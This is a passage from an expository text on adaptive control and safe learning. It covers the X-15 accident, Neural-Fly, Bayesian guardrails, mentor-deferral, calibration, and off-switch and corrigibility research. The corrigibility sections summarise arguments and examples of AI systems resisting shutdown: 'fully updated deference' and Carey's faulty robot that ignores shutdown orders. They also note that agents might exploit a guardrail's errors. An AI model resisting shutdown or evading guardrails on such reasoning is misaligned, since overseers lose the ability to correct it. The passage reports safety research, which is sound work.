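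NASA engineers met a similar problem in Learn-to-Fly, a project in which an aircraft estimates its own aerodynamics in flight and adjusts its controller to match. *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, by Snyder, Bacon and colleagues, describes the development of a glider called Woodstock. The estimator worked well with a simple controller, and the Learn-to-Fly controller worked well when given perfect aerodynamic data, even after the engineers added errors and delays. When the estimator and the Learn-to-Fly controller ran together, one or more control surfaces buzzed intermittently at high frequency, and some estimates of the surfaces' effects were wrong by 30% to 50%.

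Filtering the noise and making the controller less aggressive did not help. The engineers built a second, gentler controller, which did not buzz even though some of its estimates were just as inaccurate. They eventually fixed the original problem by changing which terms the estimator could use, for example by removing a cubic term that extrapolated badly and adding terms for combinations of variables. Testing the estimator and the controller separately had not revealed the fault. The project later flew both a stable and an unstable aircraft successfully.

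### Persistent excitation

An estimator can learn the effect of a quantity only if that quantity varies in the data. Suppose the air pushes on a drone with a force of a₁ + a₂v newtons, where v is the drone's speed in m/s and the true value of both coefficients is 1. At a constant 2 m/s, the force is 3 newtons. The estimates (a₁, a₂) = (1, 1) and (3, 0) both predict this, but at 6 m/s the first correctly predicts 7 newtons and the second predicts 3.

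Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. If φ is the row of signals that multiply the coefficients, here (1, v), there must be a window length T and a positive number δ such that

$$\int_t^{t+T}\phi(\tau)^{\top}\phi(\tau)\,d\tau \succeq \delta I\qquad\text{for every } t$$

In words, every window of length T must contain at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of coefficients. Flying at constant speed does not meet this condition because raising a₁ by 2 and lowering a₂ by 1 changes nothing the drone can measure.

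With very little excitation, small errors can change the estimates a lot. Suppose the speed wobbles by 0.05 m/s around 2 m/s, and the force sensor reads 0.1 newtons too high at the top of each wobble and 0.1 too low at the bottom. A least-squares fit then raises a₂ from 1 to 3 and lowers a₁ from 1 to −3. The prediction at 2 m/s is still exactly right, so nobody watching the drone cruise would notice a problem, but the prediction at 6 m/s is now 15 newtons instead of 7.

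Engineers can add excitation on purpose. The Learn-to-Fly software adds small test movements to the control surfaces, but a good controller treats them as disturbances and suppresses the motion that the estimator needs, which Snyder and colleagues call a paradox. Their estimator updated its model only during the test movements. Engineers can also vary the commanded flight path, but a guarantee of fast convergence from any starting point requires variation in the signals φ themselves, which also depend on how the aircraft responds. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues point out in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* that engineers often assume a sufficiently varied command is enough.

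### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA flew from 1959 to 1968, to altitudes of more than 100 km. Of the three aircraft, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller. It learned only three numbers, the gains for pitch, roll and yaw, and was not a neural network. Each gain set how far the control surfaces moved to correct a given error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. The surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the aircraft needs a high gain there, but the same gain causes oscillation in dense air.

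The X-15's adaptive flight control system raised each gain until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and lowered the gain if the oscillation exceeded a set level (NASA, *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System*, 1971). The designers therefore did not need accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics in advance. The system flew 65 times from December 1961, and NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain controllers for flights out of the atmosphere.

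The method relied on detecting the oscillation. On two flights, large or rapid commands saturated the electronics, which masked the oscillation, and the gain rose beyond the stable limit. The control surfaces then reached their maximum speed and could not keep up. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so when pitch control used all their movement, the pilot briefly could not control roll.

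In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe the X-15's fatal flight on November 15, 1967. An electrical disturbance slightly degraded control during the climb. The aircraft's heading began to drift, and after peaking at 266,000 feet (81 km), it entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was upside down in a steep dive. The adaptive system then began to oscillate, which prevented further recovery. According to NASA, saturation had removed the damping, and the aircraft's motions continued until the forces broke it apart, killing Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

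On this account, the adaptive system made the dive unrecoverable, though it did not cause the spin. Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the oscillation, but not the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight. It calculates how much of the tracking error comes from saturated actuators and learns only from the rest, so it does not react to errors that no change in gain could correct. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. One simulation, with a fault whose size they chose, does not support so broad a claim.

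### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that engineers knew the basic structure of the machine. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what could happen without that assumption. Their controller has to make a machine's output y follow the output y_M of a reference model. In a slightly rearranged notation, its action is

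$$u=k_r r-Ky$$

where r is the command and K is the feedback gain. The controller adapts both gains. The rule for K, with an adaptation rate of 1, is

$$\dot K = y\,e,\qquad e=y-y_M$$

The designer assumes the machine follows the equation ẏ = −y + 2u, which is stable for every positive K. The real machine also has a fast, heavily damped response that the equation leaves out. With that response included, the machine is stable only for fixed values of K up to about 17, and the simulations started with K at 0.65.

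Now add a small, regular disturbance, such as electrical hum, to the measured output. It appears in both y and e, so their product contains the square of a sine wave. A sine wave averages zero, but its square averages one half. If an oscillation of amplitude A remains in the output, K therefore rises at an average rate of about

$$\dot K\approx\tfrac12A^2$$

K rises by 0.125 per second when the disturbance has an amplitude of 0.5, and by 0.00125 per second when the amplitude is 0.05. The smaller disturbance still destabilises the machine, but takes about a hundred times as long.

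In one simulation with a constant command and a disturbance of amplitude 0.5, the output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but K drifted until the system became unstable. An operator who monitored only the tracking error would have had no warning. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe this kind of slow drift as a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

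Rohrs and colleagues also found a faster way for the system to become unstable. When the command contained a wave at 16.1 radians a second, the machine's response lagged by half a cycle, so the corrections reinforced the error. The system became unstable even though its gains at that moment would have been safe if held fixed. Testing saved gain settings one by one would not have revealed the danger.

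They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, and treats it as one of several failures that researchers have since explained and found ways to remedy.

### Leakage, dead zones and bounds

Leakage adds a term that constantly pulls the gain towards zero:

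$$\dot K=y\,e-\sigma K$$

If the disturbance pushes K upwards at 0.125 a second and σ is 0.1, K settles at about 1.25 instead of growing without limit. But the pull also acts when there is no error. K would then lose half its value in seven seconds and keep falling until the tracking became poor enough to push it up again. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) describes leakage as simple, with a convergence rate that the engineer can choose. Its drawbacks are poor transient behaviour and a remaining error that nobody can calculate in advance, because it depends on the unknown true parameter. The estimate also stops being a reliable measurement of that parameter.

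A dead zone switches learning off when the error is small. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) describes a version in which the parameters stay constant while the error is within a chosen limit Φ, and the system converges to that limit. A dead zone stops the drift in the Rohrs example if Φ is larger than the error that the disturbance causes, so the engineer has to know roughly how large the disturbance will be. The controller also never learns to correct errors smaller than Φ.

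The engineer can also set limits on the parameters, and the software cancels any update that would cross them. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that suitable limits keep every signal in the system bounded for any command. The proof covers a class of machines with one main variable, including the one in the Rohrs example. It does not guarantee good tracking, because bounded signals can still oscillate badly. But a limit on the parameters is easy to state and check, and it holds even if the feedback is faulty.

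### Neural-Fly's adaptation law

Neural-Fly combines several of these ideas. Its trained network takes 11 inputs, which describe the drone's velocity, orientation and rotor commands, and produces four outputs that represent patterns of aerodynamic force. The controller weights these four outputs separately for each of three directions, so it adapts only 12 coefficients in flight.

During training, a second network was trained to predict the wind condition from the first network's four outputs, while the first was trained to make this prediction difficult. This kept information about the particular wind in the coefficients and out of the shared patterns. O'Connell and colleagues also limited how steeply the first network's outputs can change with its inputs, because their stability argument depends on this limit. Training took 5 minutes on a desktop computer.

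In flight, the controller updates the coefficients â by

$$\dot{\hat a}=-\lambda\hat a\;-\;P\phi^{\top}R^{-1}(\phi\hat a-y)\;+\;P\phi^{\top}s$$

Here y is the measured aerodynamic force, R describes its noise, and s combines the errors in velocity and position. The three terms have different jobs:

- **−λâ** is leakage. It pulls the coefficients towards zero, which corresponds to the drone's standard model without any extra wind force.
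- **−PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y)** reacts to prediction error. If the predicted force is too high, it lowers the coefficients responsible.
- **+Pφᵀs** reacts to tracking error. If the drone is moving too far or too fast in one direction, it raises the estimated force in that direction, and the controller pushes back harder.

The matrix P sets how strongly each coefficient responds, and changes according to

$$\dot P=-2\lambda P+Q-P\phi^{\top}R^{-1}\phi P$$

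where Q is the process noise. The first two terms of the adaptation law and this equation together form a Kalman filter in continuous time. In Bayesian terms, λ states how quickly the wind returns to normal and Q how quickly it changes. A repair that engineers devised to stop parameters from drifting therefore has the same form as a prior belief about the weather.

The tracking term does not come from Bayes' rule. O'Connell and colleagues warn that simply connecting the Kalman filter to the controller can make the drone unstable, and they added this term to guarantee stability. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like energy and must decrease for the system to settle:

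$$V=s^{\top}Ms+\tilde a^{\top}P^{-1}\tilde a$$

M is the drone's inertia and ã is the error in the coefficients. A wrong coefficient pushes the drone off course, which adds −2sᵀφã to the rate of change of V. This term can be positive, so an error in the coefficients can increase the tracking error. The tracking term adds +2sᵀφã, which cancels −2sᵀφã. The remaining terms reduce V, apart from those due to noise, an imperfect model and changes in the wind.

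### Flight results

The researchers flew a 2.6 kg drone in a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. Two of the three baselines, L1 adaptive control and incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), estimate the extra force directly from recent measurements. The third is a conventional nonlinear controller. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
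|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly's update without the network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The average improvement was 66% over the conventional controller, 42% over L1 and 35% over INDI. The same update without the network did about as well as INDI, so the network accounts for most of the advantage over the two adaptive baselines. The network can predict how the force will change as the drone turns, while the other methods have to wait for a new measurement.

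The training data covered only steady winds up to 6.1 m/s. Neural-Fly still had the lowest error in every condition, but its lead over INDI shrank to 14% in the strongest wind. A network trained on a lighter drone of a different design did almost as well as the original. In an outdoor flight using GPS, in winds up to 4.9 m/s, the mean error was 7.5 cm.

### What the stability proof assumes

The theorem states that the position error shrinks exponentially to within a limit of

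$$\sup_t\big[\,C_1\|d\|+C_2\|\epsilon\|+C_3(\lambda\|a\|+\|\dot a\|)\,\big]$$

where d is the force that no setting of the coefficients can reproduce, ε is the measurement noise, a is the best setting for the current wind, and ȧ is how fast that setting changes. The theorem does not require persistent excitation. Even if all the network's outputs were zero, leakage would keep the coefficients bounded.

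The proof assumes that the desired path is smooth, that the noise is bounded, and that the drone follows the standard equations of motion and delivers the force the controller commands. It also treats time as continuous, while the real controller ran at 50 steps a second. The equation for P therefore had to be computed in steps, and a simple method for doing this sometimes produced an invalid matrix, so the researchers replaced it with a more careful one. They also measured delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds, which the theorem does not include.

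They write that the interaction between planning and learning near the actuators' limits needs further research. The X-15's system, the best-known fatal example, failed when its actuators were saturated, so the proof does not cover it. Abrupt changes in the wind or the aircraft are also a problem because they make ȧ extremely large, and the guaranteed limit grows with it. After a fault such as the cut propeller in Xing and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the drone may not deliver the requested force.

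Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the error is bounded. The bound may be larger than the distance to the nearest wall, and it depends on d, which nobody knows in advance for a wind outside the training data.

### Regions certified as safe

Other methods use the model's uncertainty to work out where a machine can safely go while it learns. Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at speed v and can brake at a rate b. The wind is pushing it towards the wall with an acceleration that it estimates as w, with a standard deviation σ. If it allows for two standard deviations, it can stop in time as long as its distance x from the wall satisfies

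$$x\ge\frac{v^2}{2(b-w-2\sigma)}$$

The positions and speeds that meet this condition form the safe region. With b at 6 m/s² and both w and σ at 1 m/s², a drone flying towards the wall at 3 m/s must start braking 1.5 m away. Once more data have reduced σ to 0.25 m/s², it can wait until it is 1 m away, so the safe region grows as the drone learns.

A safety filter applies this condition to each action. The learned policy flies the drone until its next action would take the drone out of the region, and then the filter brakes instead. The filter doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it suits a neural network whose weights keep changing. It does need a correct model of the braking and the delays.

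Lyapunov methods certify a policy by finding a region in which an energy-like quantity decreases under every model still consistent with the data, so that the machine always returns to its target. This is stronger than a guarantee that the machine will avoid a wall, but engineers have to repeat the calculation whenever the policy changes.

Reachability analysis calculates every state from which some sequence of actions can avoid danger, even under the worst disturbance considered. It can find the largest safe region of the three methods, but the usual calculation divides the possible states into a grid that can become very large. With 100 values for each of a drone's three position and three velocity coordinates, the grid has a trillion cells.

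All three guarantees depend on σ. If the drone's wind estimate is overconfident and the real push is 4 m/s², a drone that waits until it is 1 m from the wall hits it at about 2.2 m/s. The networks with saturated weights described earlier would be dangerous here because their uncertainty shrinks too far, which expands the safe region when it shouldn't. Neural-Fly's matrix P can't be used as σ without modification either, because the tracking term also moves the coefficients and the Kalman filter's variance doesn't account for this.

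Engineers can recalculate a certificate between rounds of retraining, as with Xing and colleagues' drone, but not between Neural-Fly's control steps. So they have to establish a guarantee for Neural-Fly before take-off, and it has to cover every value the coefficients might take.

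## Using uncertainty to explore, ask and defer

A single estimate identifies the action that looks best, while a posterior also measures how likely that estimate is to be wrong. A controller can use this information to choose what to do. The drone in the example above braked earlier because its estimate of the wind was uncertain. It could also have tried an unfamiliar manoeuvre to learn more, or asked its operator before flying on.

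### Thompson sampling

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give an example with three actions that either succeed or fail. A controller has tried actions A and B 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and action C five times, with 2 successes. If it started with a uniform prior, its posterior for an action with s successes and f failures is a beta distribution with mean

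$$\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

The means are 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.43 for C. A controller that uses only the means will always choose A, although five trials are too few to rule out that C is better. Engineers could make it choose at random some of the time, but it would then try B as often as C, even though B is almost certainly worse than A.

Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, directs the experiments to where they are useful:

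1. Draw one plausible success rate for each action from its posterior.
2. Take the action with the highest draw.
3. Observe the result and update the posterior for that action.
4. Start again with new draws.

The controller chooses each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, which is 82% for A, almost zero for B and 18% for C. As results for C accumulate, its posterior narrows, and the controller either switches from A to C or stops choosing C.

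*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, extends Thompson sampling to problems in which the best action depends on the situation. A neural network controller can apply this method by drawing one set of weights from its approximate posterior and acting as if those weights were correct. Exploration requires some spread in the posterior, so it ends when the posterior saturates.

After deployment, each of these experiments affects a user. In the example, 18% of users receive an action whose expected success rate is 17 percentage points lower than A's. This matters little for a banner advertisement. The experiments also die out in a stable world, but Russo and colleagues point out that a controller in a changing world should never stop exploring, so some users will always receive an action that is probably inferior.

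Thompson sampling also doesn't account for how bad an action might be. Suppose there is a 20% probability that a new manoeuvre would save a drone one second, and that it would otherwise crash the drone. The drone has a 20% chance of trying the manoeuvre on each flight, because that is the probability that it is the best option. Over ten flights, the chance of a crash is 71%. Russo and colleagues suggest allowing only actions whose expected reward is above a set minimum. This would exclude the manoeuvre if the engineers had anticipated the crash and given it a large enough penalty.

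### Acting on a pessimistic estimate

A cautious controller can rank actions by a low but plausible value, such as the mean minus two standard deviations. That value is 0.57 for A and 0.08 for C, so the controller keeps choosing A and never learns more about C.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine pessimism with a mentor, who is either a person or a policy known to be safe. Their idealised agent has a posterior over world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how its surroundings respond to its actions. At each step, it does the following:

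1. It collects the most probable world-models until together they hold more than a fraction β of the posterior, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case reward across these models.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn.
4. If the mentor's reward is higher than its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.

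In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a second world-model that makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and c_E is its prior probability relative to the true model's. No data from before E can separate the two models, so if β is high enough, the agent always includes the second model in its worst case and avoids E. The designers don't have to describe E or know that it is harmful.

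The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w(μ) is 1% and c_E is 0.1, keeping the probability below 1% requires a β of 0.99999. The theorem also applies to unprecedented events that would be beneficial, and it does not protect against a mentor who causes a disaster. It assumes that the true world-model is among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter say the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

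### Bayesian bounds on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. Suppose three theories about the world remain after the data so far:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
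| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 60% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posterior, is about 1.5%, but if theory 3 is true, the probability is 60%. The guardrail therefore uses the highest probability of harm under any theory that is plausible enough. A theory is plausible enough if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the more probable theories. Theory 3 doesn't qualify when α is 0.05, so the estimate is 2%, but it does when α is 0.01, which raises the estimate to 60%.

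Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the estimate. The result holds even when the agent's actions affect the data, as they do in continual learning.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions and up to 25 turns, in which any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very low α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a high α, the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the simple average, so the guarantee gave no clear practical advantage in this game. They list overcaution as an open problem. Another is that a neural network would have to estimate the bound, and the agent might learn to exploit that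 network's errors.

### Asking for help

Standard learning algorithms get their guarantees by trying every kind of behaviour, which is unacceptable if some mistakes are irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online algorithm could learn, the agent can approach the mentor's level of safety while the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents whose actions affect the situations they face later. Such an agent must apply what the mentor teaches it in one state to similar states, so the guarantee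 depends on a sound measure of similarity.

Practical systems usually compare an uncertainty score with a threshold. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model lets a larger one choose the action when its own uncertainty is too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has agents report two numbers at each step: their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about what the user wants. The software asks the user a question only when the second number passes a threshold, because a user can clarify a vague request but may not be able to help with a difficult action. Matsnev tested five language models on simulated household tasks, half of which lacked important details. On a measure that penalises both unnecessary and missing questions, scores were on average 73% higher than when agents reported a single confidence number.

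### The off-switch game

A person can also stop the controller without being asked. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has an incentive to allow this. The robot aims to maximise value for a human and is considering an action with value U to that human, but only the human knows U. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

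A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is therefore

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

This is never negative, so with a rational human the robot has no reason to disable its off switch. If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

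$$\Delta=\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)-\mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

where φ is the density of a standard Gaussian and Φ(x) is the probability that it falls below x. The table uses a mean of 1. Its last column assumes that the human makes the wrong choice at a fixed rate, and gives the rate at which waiting no longer helps.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Value of the veto | Tolerable rate of human error |
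|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

The controller has less incentive to defer as it learns. If the noise in each piece of feedback has the same standard deviation as the prior, 3 pieces reduce the standard deviation of the controller's estimate from 2 to 1, and 15 reduce it to 0.5. Waiting may also reduce utility. If interrupting someone reduces it by 0.05, the controller should ask when the standard deviation is 1 but not when it is 0.5.

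Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern with a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They don't regard every loss of deference as a fault. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

### Fully updated deference

In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *Updated deference* develops this into a general objection to basing deference on uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation to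 the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

An AI system can have a reason to resist shutdown even while it is unsure what people want, if it foresees that it could learn their goal and pursue it more competently than they can. Suppose the system is unsure which of three goals people really have. Acting at once on a compromise would achieve 40% of the best possible result, while letting people shut it down and pursue the goal themselves would achieve 70%. But if the system can avoid shutdown, work out the goal by watching people and then pursue it, it might expect to achieve 95%.

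The system defers to people because their behaviour depends on the true goal, which means that their behaviour also reveals the goal. Making the system assume that it can't learn the goal by watching people would therefore remove its reason to defer. Giving it uncertainty that no observation can resolve wouldn't preserve deference either, because it would average over the remaining possibilities and act as if the average were its fixed goal.

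The objection matters only if the system's final conclusion is wrong. *Updated deference* accepts that there would be no need to switch the system off if its prior were certain to lead to people's true values. The dispute is therefore about whether designers can write such a prior. The argument also requires a system that can plan around its own future learning and avoid shutdown, which a thermostat cannot do. The practical problem for simple controllers is that they gradually stop asking, as shown in the table.

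### A wrong model of the human

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates the −50 as +54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about what each user wants, but it calculates that the risky action is best for all of them. It therefore takes that action whatever the user orders, even if the order is to shut down. This harms half of the users who have a faulty robot, or 5% of all users, and reduces the average value by 2.5. The other 95% get at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever orders users give.

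People and controllers may also have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. New code crashes a computer running the old version, while old code fails harmlessly on the new version. If the assistant always asks, the best average result is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. Acting without asking is therefore sometimes best for the user, even when the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the optimal assistant defer less often.

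### Keeping some deference

One reply is to stop the uncertainty from disappearing. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference to an imperfectly rational human, and raises the question of whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring. Process noise maintains uncertainty by keeping the standard deviation above a minimum. If that minimum is 1, a veto in the example above stays worth 0.083 however long the controller learns. Adding process noise is reasonable when people's wishes change, because each new decision then contains new information. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Process noise also doesn't answer the objection about fully updated deference, because a capable system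 could track changing wishes without giving up control.

Another response is to make deference a fixed rule. In Carey's example, hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders raises the average value to 0.9. The user orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does something else. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the shutdown order works, it does so, and the loss returns. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't solve the problem either, since a large reward makes even a correct robot shut itself down.

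Later proposals try to remove the incentive to avoid correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lets a system reject updates but calculates its reward as if it had rejected them, whether or not it did. Rejecting an update therefore brings no extra reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of built-in objectives, including one about keeping the off switch working, can guarantee deference in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses the suggestion that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown may produce a stable tendency to accept correction. People can test a built-in rule separately from the controller's beliefs, and the rule doesn't weaken merely because the controller has become more certain.

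### Whether neural networks' uncertainty is good enough

All the methods that rely on uncertainty need the controller's uncertainty estimates to be roughly right. If the true standard deviation is 2 but the controller calculates 0.5, it values a veto at 0.004 instead of 0.396, so it doesn't ask. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

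In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate whether coding agents built on the same models had solved 100 difficult programming tasks.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | Chance of ranking a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
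| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column matters most for deciding when to ask a person. Engineers can correct overall overconfidence by rescaling the estimates against known results, which almost eliminated the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, and 50% in that column is no better than chance. A threshold on these estimates would therefore send a person good work nearly as often as bad work. Telling the models to search for bugs reduced the share of failed tasks that they confidently rated as successes from 72% to 45%. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact figures are out of date.

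Calibration gets worse when conditions change, which is when a controller most needs to ask for help. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 frozen image networks, training only a small final layer to classify satellite and aerial images. On clear images, average accuracy was 84% and confidence was close to that. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 15%, but the networks remained so confident that a rule for sending doubtful images to a person would have sent almost none.

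Rescaling the confidence on clear images did not prevent the decline, and neither did averaging five separately trained final layers. A Bayesian final layer roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Calibration on clear images also barely predicted which network would be best calibrated under cloud, so an operator can't rely on a test in normal conditions to choose a network that will ask for help when it should.

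Other results are more encouraging. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method with a lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of image corruption tested. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) proposes two lightweight corrections for the miscalibration it found in robot controllers that take camera images and everyday-language instructions as input. However, a method that beats the alternatives can still produce confidence scores that are too inaccurate for deciding when a person should intervene. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) notes that raw uncertainty scores need explicit calibration before they can support reliable guarantees. For irreversible actions, such as deleting files, requiring the controller to always ask is safer than using a confidence threshold, because the requirement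 still works when the controller is confidently wrong.

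## Feedback loops between the controller, its data and its users

A controller's uncertainty estimates depend on its data. After deployment, its actions partly determine those data, which creates a feedback loop. The controller may stop collecting data about an option it wrongly rejected. Its predictions may change the outcomes it is predicting. It may also learn to please or steer the people who rate it, whether or not this is good for them. These problems have different causes and need different remedies.

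### Options the controller stops trying

Suppose a controller chooses between a familiar action with a known success rate of 0.3 and a new action with a true success rate of 0.7. The controller is greedy, which means that it always takes the action with the highest estimated success rate. With a uniform prior, its first estimate for the new action is 0.5, so it tries the action and fails. The estimate falls to 1/3, which is still above 0.3, so the controller tries again. It fails again, and the estimate falls to

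$$\frac{1+0}{2+2}=0.25$$

After two failures with the new action, the familiar one looks better, so the controller never tries the new action again and gets no data that could correct its estimate. About 9 in 100 such controllers would see two failures in a row and get stuck with the familiar action, which succeeds 30% of the time, instead of the new one, which succeeds 70% of the time.

The posterior is reasonable, since it gives the new action a 34% chance of being better than the familiar one. The greedy rule ignores that chance, whereas Thompson sampling would try the new action again about a third of the time. If the controller had overestimated the new action, it would have kept trying that action and discovered the mistake, so the errors that last are mostly underestimates.

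*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved that the problem extends beyond very small samples. In its model, customers choose between two products one after another, and each sees all the earlier results. If everyone picks the product that looks best, there is a substantial chance that nearly everyone ends up with the worse one. This also holds for Bayesian customers with beta distributions like the one above. Pessimism about uncertain options doesn't help. A small share of optimists greatly reduces the losses, because they keep trying the neglected product and everyone else sees the results.

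Greedy learning works in some problems. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that a greedy learner can get stuck when there is a "decoy", a false hypothesis that correctly predicts the results of the chosen action but wrongly implies that this action is the best. Repeating the action never contradicts the hypothesis. In the example above, the decoy is the hypothesis that the familiar action succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 25%. If the controller knew that the two rates must add up to 100%, the familiar action's 30% would imply 70% for the new one, and there would be no decoy.

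Variety among users can also replace deliberate experiments. When rewards depend linearly on each user's situation and those situations vary enough, a greedy controller learns what it needs from serving them. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that greedy learning can also do well when there are many options and little time. These exceptions matter because, as Slivkins and colleagues point out, an experiment burdens the current user mainly for the benefit of later ones.

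### Outcomes that nobody sees

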